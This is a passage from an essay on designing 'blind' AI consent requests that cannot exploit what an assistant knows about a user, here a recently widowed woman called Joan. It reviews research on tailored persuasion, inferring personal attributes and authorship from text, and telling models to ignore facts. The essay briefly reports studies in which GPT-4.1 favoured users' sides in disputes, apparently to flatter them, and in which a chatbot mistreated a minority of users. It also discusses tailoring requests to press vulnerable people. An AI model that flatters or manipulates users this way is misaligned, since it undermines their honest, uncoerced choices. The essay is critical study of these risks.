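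Porat and Strahilevitz would also personalize the terms that apply when people don't choose for themselves. A small group of "guinea pigs" would get plenty of information and time to choose. Everyone else would start with the terms chosen by the guinea pigs who most resembled them. Joan's spending limit might then be the one that well-informed people with similar habits had picked. This uses her data to estimate what she would choose on reflection, which is better than using it to get her to agree.

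Porat and Strahilevitz discuss several objections to personalized terms, including abuse by merchants, stereotyping and privacy, and concede that some of them have force. Abuse is the most serious objection for consent requests. Someone who can leave out the warnings that are irrelevant to Joan can also leave out the ones that would make her refuse, and she can't see what is missing.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, defends personalization more broadly. Its stated mission is to promote policies that accelerate innovation and boost productivity, so one would expect it to be wary of restrictions. ITIF president Daniel Castro argues in *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026) that people have too little time and attention to assess all their options, so systems that remember them and filter the options increase their practical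 autonomy. He also argues that constant permission prompts reduce autonomy by making tools tiresome to use, and wants governments to "regulate harmful outcomes, not memory, learning, or personalization itself".

Most of Castro's examples are services that help someone choose a route, a film or a product. The company running a navigation app usually doesn't mind which road the driver takes, but a company that asks for access to Joan's bank account wants her to say yes. The complaint about prompts is a good one, but it is about how often systems ask, and a system that doesn't use its model of the person can ask just as rarely as one that tailors its requests.

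Castro accepts that regulators should act against systems that exploit vulnerable users or obscure material information. That harm can be hard to find afterwards because, as Williams and colleagues found, a model can mistreat a small minority of users while its average scores look normal. One of Castro's own examples of good practice is a restriction on inputs, in which Uber says it doesn't use a customer's battery level or phone model to set prices.

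### What tailoring does to trust, reliance and disclosure

Recent experiments give little support to the assumption, behind the arguments for tailoring, that it helps people. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, had 407 people in the UK consider a flood barrier for an invented city. They read an expert recommendation on how much money to set aside for the project's risks, approved or rejected that budget, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to a GPT-5.4 assistant that argued against the experts, using the same prepared arguments in every version. Some versions explained the arguments through the person's job, studies or hobbies, some were warm, with praise and emojis, and some did both.

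The plain version reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone and warmth alone each weakened the effect by about 7 points. The version with both came within 4 points of the plain one, too close to tell apart. Neither feature detectably changed people's trust in the assistant or their final decision. In every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. No group reconsidered the budget without a chat, so some of these people may have changed their minds anyway, although only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it.

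The tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and their analogies added nothing about the budget. Yazan and colleagues suggest that this padding may have weakened the arguments, so an analogy from Joan's hobbies would probably add little to a consent request.

Google DeepMind's five-day trial of relationship advice also found that personalization could put people off at first. After the first session, both personalized groups were less willing to act on the chatbot's advice than the group whose chatbot had no personal information, though the gap narrowed over the following days. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel presumptuous if it seems to know people before they have become acquainted. But one of the two personalized chatbots drew only on earlier sessions, so it had nothing to draw on in the first. Its instructions to personalize may have been enough to cause the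 difference.

By the end, the personalized groups reported no more disclosure than the control group, and no more regret about what they had shared. But when the researchers counted disclosures in the transcripts, the group whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions averaged 3.34, against 3.04 for the control group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, though the count rose faster from day to day in the memory group. In a final task about unusual uses for a household object, the memory group accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions but no more of its impossible ones. These results are exploratory and need replication. They suggest that people may tell an assistant with a memory more without noticing, which would give it more material for later requests.

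The medical argument depends on tailoring helping people understand a decision, but neither experiment tested whether it does. An experimenter could test this by showing people either a plain or a tailored request, then asking them what the spending limit was, how to cancel and what would happen if they refused.

### What people accept

For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew inferences about people from their own ChatGPT histories, and 18 regular users rated 215 of the inferences. Average comfort was about 4 out of 5, and most people were more curious than upset. Yet 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. The 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of only 1.74.

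Participants didn't welcome every inference they judged accurate. Of the 166 they judged accurate, they thought 23 were of little use for the system to know. Their comfort also depended on who would use the inference, averaging 3.75 if the chatbot company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that would act on the person's behalf. They were most protective of inferences about relationships.

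Most participants also cared whether a use matched their reason for sharing something. This is a useful test for Joan's records. She told the assistant about her rash so that it would keep penicillin away from her, and a warning in a request serves that purpose. She talked about Tom because she missed him, and using that to get access to her bank account is unrelated to why she brought him up. The participants were mostly young and familiar with AI, and Monteiro and colleagues didn't ask them about consent requests, so their ratings aren't enough to decide which facts a request may use.

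### Sorting Joan's facts

Whether the blind requester should get a fact depends on what the fact would change in the request. The requester should get facts that make the request true or complete, such as a drug allergy or which account the money will leave, and facts that make it understandable, such as the person's language, reading level or a disability. It should not get facts about the person's grief, loneliness, past refusals or values, because these usually only make a yes more likely.

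For the bill-paying request, suppose also that the electricity account is still in Tom's name and the supplier won't take payments from Joan's assistant until she changes the name. Her pension arrives at the end of the month, so a large bill before then could overdraw her bank account. She needs large print, and in the spring she turned down an offer to manage her shopping budget.

| Fact about Joan | What it would change | What the blind requester gets |
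|---|---|---|
| Linked bank account | States where the money comes from | The account's last four digits |
| Pension arrives late in the month | Warns of a possible overdraft | The lowest balance expected |
| Electricity account in Tom's name | Says that this bill isn't covered yet | "Account holder's name needs changing" |
| Reads English, needs large print | Makes the request readable | Language and print size |
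| Aged 71 | Nothing further | Nothing |
| Tom used to pay the bills | Allows "the way he did" | Nothing |
| Hates being a burden to Claire | Makes refusing feel selfish | Nothing |
| Cried over a bill, writes late at night | Shows when she is least likely to resist | Nothing |
| Refused a similar offer in the spring | Helps the writer get round her objection | Nothing |
| Tom died five weeks ago | Allows sympathy; may affect when to ask | Nothing about the death |

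The third row shows how to handle a fact that matters for a painful reason. Joan needs to know that the assistant can't yet pay the electricity bill, and the requester can tell her so without knowing why the account is in the wrong name. Similarly, the requester can use large print without knowing the name of an eye disease. In general, the requester should be told how a fact affects the request, but not the personal history behind it.

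Joan's refusal in the spring needs to be treated separately, because someone who has said no has an interest in not being asked again. The company could set the same limit for everybody on how often it repeats any type of request, for instance once every six months. The scheduling software would then need the date of the last request but not Joan's reasons for refusing.

Facts that make a request true or complete also have to be reliably available. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, tested assistants that run on a person's own device and have limited memory. They wrote 100 conversations in which a user mentioned facts such as a penicillin allergy in passing, among requests about the weather and shopping. The model recalled these facts 97% of the time with its full working memory, but no more than 1% of the time when it had to discard 80% of that memory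 before being asked about them.

In 99% of the failures, the assistant asked the user for the information again instead of inventing an answer. The conversations were artificial, and an assistant that keeps separate written notes might do much better. Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping safety-critical facts in a separate store that people can audit. For Joan, this could be a short list headed "Allergies" that she can check and correct. The blind requester would receive any entry relevant to the medicine.

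### When the bereavement affects the timing

A considerate friend wouldn't ask Joan for standing control of her bank account five weeks after Tom's funeral. His death doesn't help explain the terms, but it does affect whether this is a good time for her to decide. A system that ignores everything it knows about her life will ask at ten in the morning on the day after she links her account.

One solution would be to let personal facts delay a request but never bring it forward. That would protect Joan from a system that waits for a bad night to ask. But the system might still learn which length of delay gets the most acceptances, so every delay would have to be the same length. Delay could also hurt Joan, because her bills keep arriving and she may want help with them now more than she ever will again.

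The delay would also mean that someone had decided for her that she is in no state to decide. *Montgomery* lets doctors withhold information if they reasonably think disclosure would seriously harm the patient's health. The UK Supreme Court called this a limited exception and said doctors must not use it to stop a patient from making a choice they think is bad for her. A policy of keeping decisions from recently bereaved people deserves similar suspicion, even if the motive is kind.

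For household bills, the company can do most of what is needed without knowing about Tom. It can let every user choose between paying this one bill and paying all future bills. It can also tell everyone that there is no deadline for giving this authority, and that anyone going through a difficult time may prefer to wait or talk it over with someone they trust. A 22-year-old student would get the same message and could ignore it.

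A fixed delay makes more sense for decisions that are hard to undo, such as selling a house. The system should tell the person that it is waiting and why, and let them end the wait. This would be an exception to the blind rule for timing, so the company would need to write it down in advance.

### Facts that both inform and press

Joan has paid the electricity bill late twice since the summer, which cost her £24 in charges. This is relevant to whether she wants help, so a request that mentioned it would arguably be more complete, but it would also remind her of the bill that made her cry. The overdraft warning is relevant too, but it gives her a reason to refuse. A company deciding case by case could easily conclude that the late charges are essential and the overdraft warning is unnecessary.

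The company can avoid this by settling the wording of the request before it knows who will receive it. Each user's request would state how much they paid in late charges over the past year, even if they paid nothing, and the lowest balance expected if the assistant pays their bills. The amounts would differ, but every user would see the same two kinds of figure. Joan may still find the line about charges more painful than someone else would. If the fact bears on the decision, that pain comes with telling her the truth, and the company can reduce it by giving the sum without comment.

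Values are harder to sort. Mentioning Joan's wish not to burden Claire would only add pressure, but a vegetarian asked to approve an order for capsules would want to know that they contain gelatine, a fact that matters entirely because of a value. The simplest answer is to tell everybody about the gelatine, so that the requester never needs to know who is vegetarian. But if the company does this for every fact that might matter to somebody, it will produce the long notices that Porat and Strahilevitz complain about. Past a certain length, the company has to rely on people asking questions.

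### Who should choose the permitted fields

The company shouldn't make the final decision about which facts to use, since it benefits when the person consents. *Montgomery* took a similar decision away from doctors. The judges accepted that assessing the risks of an operation is a matter of medical skill, but said that deciding whether to tell the patient about them is not, because the patient has a right to decide which risks to run. If the decision had been left to doctors, how much patients were told could have depended on how much respect their doctor thought they were owed.

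The person could instead choose which facts a request uses, but people have trouble using such controls. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues found that 68% of the ChatGPT users they asked didn't know that the chatbot kept an editable list of memories, including 55% of those who had something on the list. After looking at their memories, 91% said they would keep using the feature. But at the end of the study, after seeing their chatbots personalize a series of answers, only 26% still wanted personalization on.

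In a separate survey, Wang and colleagues asked 1,200 people to write instructions on what a chatbot should personalize. Many answers were too vague to follow, such as a request to personalize "where a unique response is required". Some people's instructions also conflicted with their own answers about particular questions. Any screen that asks Joan whether requests may use her health records is itself a consent request, so it could not use the AI's model of her either.

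**Fixing the fields by regulation** spares people this work and gives an inspector a list to check. But a regulator can't foresee every fact that will matter, such as a patient having only one eye. The regulator also has to decide how a general list should treat facts such as race and gender, on which people have good reasons to want opposite things. In the survey, Black participants were more worried than white participants about getting both stereotyped answers and generic ones, which Wang and colleagues call a double bind. Monteiro and colleagues similarly warn that banning whole categories of inference would restrict too much, because comfort varied widely within most categories.

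**Offering a personal explanation afterwards** comes closest to the dialogue the court wanted. Joan would read the blind request first and could then press a button marked "What would this mean for me?" By then she would have seen the terms, and she would be the one asking for her records to be used. However, an explanation from the assistant would put her back in conversation with the system that holds information about Tom, and in political experiments a live exchange persuaded people more than a single message did. She might also not know that there is anything to ask about. The court in *Montgomery* endorsed an Australian judge's warning against disregarding what mattered to a particular patient merely because she hadn't asked certain questions.

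No one of these is enough, but they can be combined. A regulator could require the facts that make a request true or complete, such as the allergy and the overdraft, so that they appear whether or not anyone asks. The person could choose the language and format, which are easy to understand and change. The request could leave out everything else until the person presses the button. The explanation should then cover only the consequences of saying yes or no, with no way to accept. Joan would go back to the blind request to give her answer.

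## What a system can infer about a person without a profile

The blind requester may be able to infer Joan's age or bereavement from a few ordinary sentences, so the company needs to know what the requester could learn from any text it still receives.

Discussions of this problem often conflate three questions: whether a text contains clues to a fact about a person, whether the model internally represents that fact as it processes the text, and whether it then writes something different. The answers can differ, since a model might guess a person's age correctly when asked and still send them the same request as everyone else, or it might write to them differently without being able to state their age. For consent requests, the third question matters most, because the leak occurs when the model changes what it writes.

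### How ordinary text gives a person away

Suppose Joan types this one morning in October:

> Morning love, when do the clocks go back? He always did the car and I did the cooker. And is the 14 still going to the Infirmary with the top road shut? I've got my knees on Thursday.

She hasn't stated her age, her town or anything about her marriage. But a language model learned its skills by predicting the next words in a vast amount of text, and prediction is easier with some idea of who is writing. A person who writes "cooker" will probably write "petrol" later on, and not "gas". Training therefore leaves the model with associations between ways of writing and kinds of people, as well as general knowledge of places, jobs and habits. Joan's message contains several sorts of clue:

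- The vocabulary is British, and "love" as a greeting fits some regions better than others.
- The topic, a hospital visit about her knees, is more common among older people. She is also going by bus although the household had a car, so she may not drive.
- The names narrow down the place. Only some British towns have a hospital that people call the Infirmary. If she had signed the message "Joan", her own name would have suggested her sex and roughly when she was born.
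- The past tense in "he always did the car" suggests that a man used to share the household jobs and no longer does.

Most of these clues reveal little alone, but together they narrow the possibilities quickly. Suppose 40 towns have an Infirmary, a number 14 bus goes to it in a quarter of those towns, and a main road is closed this week in one in ten of that quarter. That leaves 40 × ¼ × 1/10 = 1 town.

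The same thing happens with clues that only shift the odds. Suppose 5% of the assistant's users are widowed, or odds of 1 to 19. If widowed people are four times as likely as others to mention a hospital visit about their knees, that clue raises the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17%. If they are also twenty times as likely to describe a man's household jobs in the past tense, the odds become 80 to 19, or about 81%. These numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the two clues are independent, which real clues often aren't. The model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but clues can add up in its guesses in much the same way. Its guess may also be wrong, since the man could be a son who moved to Leeds.

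### How accurate the guesses are

Staab and colleagues made the first large measurement of how well language models infer personal attributes from text in *Beyond Memorization* (2023), using the comments of real Reddit users. According to a survey, *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), annotators labelled 520 profiles by hand with eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. GPT-4 got 84.6% of the attributes right on its first guess. The best results reached about 95% when a model could make three guesses, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of paying people to do the work. The survey notes that people can make such inferences too, so the models' contribution is speed and low cost.

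Later tests on similar material give similar figures. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of profiling people with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On invented posts labelled with the same eight attributes, the methods were right 86.7% to 88.7% of the time. On real comments by 208 Reddit users, a direct prompt got age and sex right 92.1% of the time, even though the researchers had removed comments that directly revealed the answer.

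Khan and colleagues also had their method cite the comments behind each guess, which made up about 3% of a typical person's history. GPT-4o was right 51.9% of the time when it saw only the cited comments, against 7.5% when it saw the same number of random ones. So a few remarks contain much of the evidence, but the gap between 51.9% and the results for full histories suggests that the rest also helps. Deleting the most revealing messages would therefore not make Joan's two years of conversation safe to hand over.

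A system can also infer moods and mental states. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which a model inferred roughly nine attributes from each of 240 synthetic conversations. Its first guess was right for 74.6% of the mental health attributes and 80.4% of the demographic and economic ones. It was right about marital status more than 90% of the time.

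Real conversations with chatbots are much harder to infer from. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6, a strong open-weight model, thousands of single conversations between volunteers and chatbots, and asked it to choose each volunteer's group in seven categories. Kimi outscored a program that always picks the most common group in only two categories, gender and English proficiency. On age, Kimi scored 50.5 out of 100 and the program scored 52.8.

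The gap between these results probably has at least two causes. A Reddit history can run to hundreds of comments, while each of Neplenbroek and colleagues' tests used one conversation. Synthetic posts and conversations also tend to contain clues because somebody put them there. Joan's full history with her assistant resembles a Reddit history, while a single question from her is closer to one of the volunteers' conversations. Withholding the history therefore removes a good deal of what the requester could infer about her, even if she has to type something to it.

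Some people face a greater risk, because a model may recognize them. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access or list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. It identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier. When Fable 5.2 put its confidence at 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time.

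How well a model can identify an author depends on how much of that person's writing was in its training data. Opus 5.5 named the author of fewer than 2% of texts by people about whom it reported no knowledge. Joan has published nothing, so a model is very unlikely to identify her. If she were a retired newspaper columnist, one paragraph might be enough to identify her, and the model could then use what it had learned about her from her columns.

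Models also make claims about people that nothing in the text supports. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) reports that all 12 models tested went beyond the evidence in 35% to 49% of their personalized claims. If Joan's words lead a model to guess wrongly that she is grieving, a request that appeals to that grief is still a leak, and it may also offend her.

### Whether the model holds a picture of the person

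When someone asks Joan's age, a model can infer it then from what she wrote. It might instead estimate her age as it reads and keep the estimate in its activations, the numbers that represent the text inside the model. Researchers look for such an estimate with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from the activations.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Meta's Llama-2-Chat-13B. The conversations were written by two language models playing users with given attributes. One set of probes read the activations after a prompt that asked the model about the user, and was right 94% to 98% of the time. The researchers took this as evidence that the model builds an internal model of its user. Another set,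 intended for steering the model's replies, read the activations at the end of the user's message and was right 91% to 96% of the time.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, published in October 2026, the independent researcher Garg (2026) tested how much of this accuracy the words alone could explain. Garg trained a simple classifier on the same conversations, using only counts of short sequences of words and letters and no language model.

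| Attribute | Word and letter counts | Probes after a question about the user | Probes at the end of the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% | 95% |

The counts did nearly as well as the probes, and slightly better on education. They still scored 91% to 98% when Garg used only the user's side of each conversation. We would therefore expect high probe scores even if the activations only carried the wording of the text and the model had drawn no conclusion about the user. The counts' scores fell to between 76% and 90% when Garg trained them on one model's conversations and tested them on the other's, so part of their accuracy came from how a particular model plays a role.

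The same method can support a probe as well as undermine it. Garg applied it to probes that detect whether a statement is true. After training on comparisons of numbers, those probes were 97% accurate on Spanish translations, where the word and letter counts did no better than chance. For user attributes the test is inconclusive, because language models wrote the conversations to display the attributes. Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal user model.

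Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on the activations of two smaller models while the models processed real conversations. In the later layers, the probes nearly always beat guessing, but their scores were low. The best scored around 70 out of 100 on a choice between two equally common groups, where guessing would score about 50. These models may therefore contain a weak trace of who the user is, though the researchers did not compare the probes with predictions based on word counts.

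This uncertainty matters to anyone who hopes to blind a request by removing attributes from a model's activations, since that approach needs something definite to remove. It matters less to a company that withholds the text, because both the probes and the word counts got their information from the text.

### Whether the answers change

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) put real user conversations before questions written by the researchers, whose right answers don't depend on who is asking. One question described a job and the user's qualifications and asked what salary to request, while others asked whether a symptom called for a doctor or whether the user qualified for a government benefit. In some of these areas, the two models tested gave Black and white users, or men and women, significantly different answers on more than half of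 the questions, although the users had not stated their race or sex.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then measured the size of such differences in the answers their models gave. Kearney and colleagues had measured shifts in the probability of a "yes", which can occur without changing any answer. Where groups differed significantly, the gap in recommended salary between the two most different groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. On yes-or-no questions, at most two answers in 50 changed. But the recommended salary could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

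The strongest predictor of these larger differences was the topic of the earlier conversation. Asked the same salary question each time, one model recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or job hunting. Younger people discuss job hunting more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower recommendations. The model could treat them differently without estimating their age.

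*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts to compare ways of signalling the same identity to a model: a first name, a question rewritten in African American English, an earlier conversation placed before the question, or a statement of the user's race and gender. The way of signalling mattered more than the group. The model's answers shifted almost identically for Black and white users who signalled their race in the same way (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation was only 0.66 when users of the same race signalled it in different ways.

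These methods could also give opposite results. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, one signal favoured Black users and another favoured white users. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports a similar reversal in how often models refuse to answer. Models refused more often when users said they were Black, and less often when users wrote in a dialect.

When asked directly, OLMo-2, one of the models Tonneau and colleagues tested, never guessed from dialect that a user was Black. Yet changing the dialect shifted its outcomes by 4% to 8%, more than for either of the other models. A company therefore can't show that a request is blind by asking the model what information it has about Joan. The model might honestly report none and still write to her differently because of how she spells or because last week's conversation was about money.

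None of these experiments involved trying to get a user's consent, and the answers were mostly "yes", "no" or a number. But the experiments show that text unrelated to a question can change the answer, which is a good reason to keep Joan's messages away from the program that writes the consent request.

### Deleting a fact and keeping its substitutes

A lender that wants to avoid racial discrimination may delete race from its records before training a program to approve loans. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork et al., 2012) discusses its well-known weakness, which is that other variables can stand in for the deleted one. If people of different races live in different districts, a program trained on addresses can reproduce much of the pattern it would have learned from race.

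A blind request has the same weakness whenever its permitted fields imply something withheld. Joan's requester receives three useful facts: she needs large print, her balance gets low before the end of the month, and the name on the electricity account needs changing. Together they suggest that she is older, has a modest income and was recently widowed. The action can reveal just as much. A request for permission to pay a funeral director reveals a death even if the company withholds everything else.

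The danger grows if the company trains the requester on who says yes, as a lender trains its program on who repays. The requester could learn, without any concept of widowhood, that people with this combination of fields respond to talk of relief and peace of mind. Permitted fields could then help it single out vulnerable users, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did.

The comparison fails because the company can delete far more data than a lender can. A lender has to tell applicants apart, so it deletes the race column but keeps a hundred others, such as income, debts and payment history, many of which correlate with race. A consent request hardly needs to tell people apart, so the company can delete a hundred columns and keep four or five, which leaves far fewer possible substitutes for the deleted data.

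The two practices also have different aims. People judge a lender largely by its results, and an approval program that never sees race may still turn down one group far more often. A blind request is meant to stop the asker from exploiting what it knows about a person. If lonely people accept the same plain request more often than others, that may be a reason to change or drop the request, but it doesn't mean that the program writing it had information about who was lonely. Somebody has to know which users are lonely to notice the pattern, so the company may need to keep those facts for checking results while withholding them from the program.

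### Before and after the person replies

If the requester writes a single message before Joan has said anything to it, it can infer things about her only from the permitted fields and the action. This limits how closely it can tailor the message, however capable the model is. Suppose the fields allow ten languages, two print sizes, five bands for the lowest balance, and a yes or no for whether the account name needs changing. That makes 10 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 200 combinations. Among a million users, an average of 5,000 people share each combination, and the requester can't tell them apart. Some groups will be much smaller, since few people need large print in the least common language, so the company should count the people in each group. Using exact balances instead of bands would make many groups tiny.

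The calculation holds only if the requester receives nothing else. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw a coding tool built on Claude quote the account holder's email address while attributing a text that the person had written. They ran nearly all their tests through a direct connection to the models instead, to keep account details out of the prompt. The software around a blind requester could likewise add a name, a location or a time of day to its prompt.

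If Joan can reply in her own words, the limit disappears. She might answer the request to pay her bills with "Is this because I was late with the electric? My husband saw to all that." She has now revealed a late payment, a marriage and probably a death, and the requester's next message can use all of it. Each further answer adds evidence, which may account for part of the extra persuasive power of conversation. A chatbot can also ask for evidence directly, and Staab and colleagues warned of chatbots that extract personal details through seemingly harmless questions.

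Joan can't be expected to guard against this. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) asked 240 people in the United States which personal attributes a model could infer from short texts, and they did little better than chance. When they were told the attribute and asked to rewrite the text to hide it, only 28% of the rewrites worked. Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective method. Replacing details with vaguer ones worked better.

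Using software to rewrite Joan's reply and hide personal details before the requester sees it doesn't remove the problem either. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model can still guess attributes from rewritten text, especially those with few possible values, such as gender. The paper's own defence adds a string of characters that makes the model decline to state the attribute, which cut the accuracy of open models from about 50% to below 5%. But a model that declines to state Joan's income may still write differently because of it, as OLMo-2 did with dialect.

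The safest design gives her only the plain request's three buttons, so the system learns one of three things from each press. She may still need to ask a question before deciding, such as whether the £300 limit applies to each bill or to the whole month. The company could write answers to common questions in advance, so that her question affects which answer she sees but not its wording. Unusual questions would have to go to a person or to the assistant that already knows her, and the assistant's answers would no longer be blind.

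Even if the requester is told nothing about Joan, it still knows about people in general and may use that knowledge to imagine a reader. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models questions that revealed nothing about who had asked them, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and told the models to infer the person's attributes. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 answered nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. When models guessed, they mostly guessed that the person was male, white, urban, well off and well educated.

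The researchers had asked for those guesses, so the experiment doesn't show that a model imagines such a reader whenever it writes. If a requester does imagine one, its plain message may suit that man better than it suits Joan. The company can reduce this risk by choosing the reader itself and using the same one for every user. For example, it could instruct the requester to write for someone who left school at sixteen and has never used online banking.

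## Telling a model to disregard what it knows

The easiest way to get a blind request is to let Joan's assistant write it with access to all her records, but add "don't use anything you know about the user" to its instructions. The company doesn't have to build anything. If the instruction proves unreliable, the company can delete some of the records before the assistant writes the request, or try to remove particular facts from the model's internal calculations.

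People are poor at disregarding what they know. In experiments on hindsight, people who have learned a fact can't accurately estimate what they would have thought without it, even when the experimenter tells them to try or pays them for accuracy. A language model might do better, since it takes no pride in having known the fact all along.

### Instructions to ignore a fact

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tests this with 65 scenarios adapted from an existing data set. In each, somebody has to make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, and yes is always the good outcome for that person. Each scenario had eight versions, for a man or a woman who was Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, for a total of 520 prompts. A ninth version left out race and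 gender and called the person "they". The model's answer to that version is its truly blind decision, so the researchers could measure how far its other answers differed from it.

They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Chinese model, and GPT-4.1, a much larger one from OpenAI. A language model chooses its next word by giving every candidate a score, called a logit. The score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is the logarithm of the odds of answering yes rather than no. A difference of 0 means even odds, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table gives the average gap, in these points, between the model's answer and its blind answer.

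| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| The same, told not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| The same, told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| The same, told to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The same, followed by a redacted version to judge instead | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the odds of a yes further from what they were when race and gender were left out. For GPT-4.1, including race and gender changed the odds by a factor of about 47, and asking it to imagine not knowing them raised that factor to about 10,000. Many of these shifts would not change the model's answer, because a model that is already 99.99% certain of yes can still become more certain.

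Part of the gap also comes from both models saying yes more readily in general when told to ignore race and gender. A shift that is the same for everyone doesn't depend on who the person is, so it isn't a leak in the sense that matters to Joan. The instructions helped somewhat with the average difference between groups, which is closer to what a blind rule forbids. But both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two of them.

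The instructions could also reverse a bias. In a scenario about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 normally favoured men by 0.67 points. When it tried to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender, it favoured women by 1.95 points. It seems to have corrected for the bias without being able to tell how large it was.

The redacted version in the last row goes further. The researchers showed the model the full scenario, then a version without race or gender, and asked it to consider only the second. The average differences between groups were no longer detectable, but the answers were still far from the blind ones. An average over 65 scenarios could also hide biases in opposite directions. So a company that pasted a clean summary beneath Joan's records and told the assistant to look only at the summary would improve matters, but the request still wouldn't be blind.

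### Asking a copy that never saw the fact

Unlike a person, a model can send a question to a fresh copy of itself and leave the fact out. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for this. The copy sees only the text that the first model sends it, and it returns an answer.

The models used the tool in a minority of cases. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted its copy in 24% of scenarios and Qwen in 30%. When told to answer as if they didn't know race or gender, GPT-4.1 did so in 35% and Qwen in 8%. When told only not to discriminate, the models hardly ever used the tool.

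The models' redactions were also incomplete. GPT-4.1 never stated race or gender in what it sent its copy, but under the instruction to ignore them it left in a "he" or "she" in 33% of its calls, and under the other instruction in 18%. Qwen did so in 78% and 65%. Sometimes a model sent the details of the scenario without the question, as if its copy had already seen the conversation.

Pronouns are among the easiest things to redact, and Joan's records would be much harder. An assistant might remove Tom's name and Joan's age but still pass on that "she has recently taken over the household bills".

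Christian and Mazor then scripted the call themselves, with race and gender properly removed, and showed the first model its copy's yes or no. Both models nearly always followed that answer. Their answers were closer to the blind ones than when they received no instruction, and the differences between groups were no longer significant. This is good evidence for leaving a fact out of the prompt, though it doesn't show much about whether a model can be trusted to remove the fact itself.

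A related experiment on flattery showed that it also matters who has the last word. The researchers gave models both sides' full accounts of 60 invented disputes, such as two flatmates arguing over the washing-up, and changed only which party was labelled the user. GPT-4.1 favoured the user's side by 9.34 points on average. Telling it not to be sycophantic, meaning not to side with users just to please them, turned it against the user by 5.94 points.

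Christian and Mazor showed GPT-4.1 the verdict of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed that verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. They read the gap as partly deliberate flattery, since the model had the unbiased answer in front of it. An assistant trained to win acceptances could likewise read a plain draft and make it more persuasive. If a fresh copy writes the request, the assistant shouldn't get to edit it.

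### Whether newer and larger models do better

GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 are old models, and some recent ones are better at holding knowledge back. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested this with characters in games. In one scene, a character overhears a sentence in Spanish, which the character doesn't speak. The model playing the character understands the sentence but has to answer as if it didn't.

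In most of their replies, the majority of the 11 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, used knowledge the character was not allowed to have, although most of the models could correctly say what the character had perceived. Most of the six proprietary models avoided this and still used what the character was allowed to know. But for two models of each kind, the result depended on incidental details, such as how the prompt laid out the facts or described the character, and the detail that mattered differed from model to model. An assistant that ignores Joan's records today might therefore stop ignoring them after someone tidies up its prompt.

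Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) more directly compare telling a model to disregard information with removing that information, using ordinary questions. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, they had users state an identity, such as being a senior citizen or unemployed, before asking an unrelated question. They tested 18 identities on three models and measured how much the quality of the answers varied with identity.

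An instruction not to use the user's identity cut this variation by 73% on a test of general knowledge, though nearly all of the reduction came from one model. On a test of refusing harmful requests, the instruction increased the variation by 32%. The alternative was to have software find each mention of identity, ask a language model whether the question depended on it, and delete it if not. That reduced the variation by between 57% and 89% on all four tests. The method resembles a set of permitted fields, except that a model decides case by case which facts to allow. The task was also easier because the users stated their identities outright, rather than implying them through remarks like "he always did the car and I did the cooker".

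### Secrets that show in a model's writing

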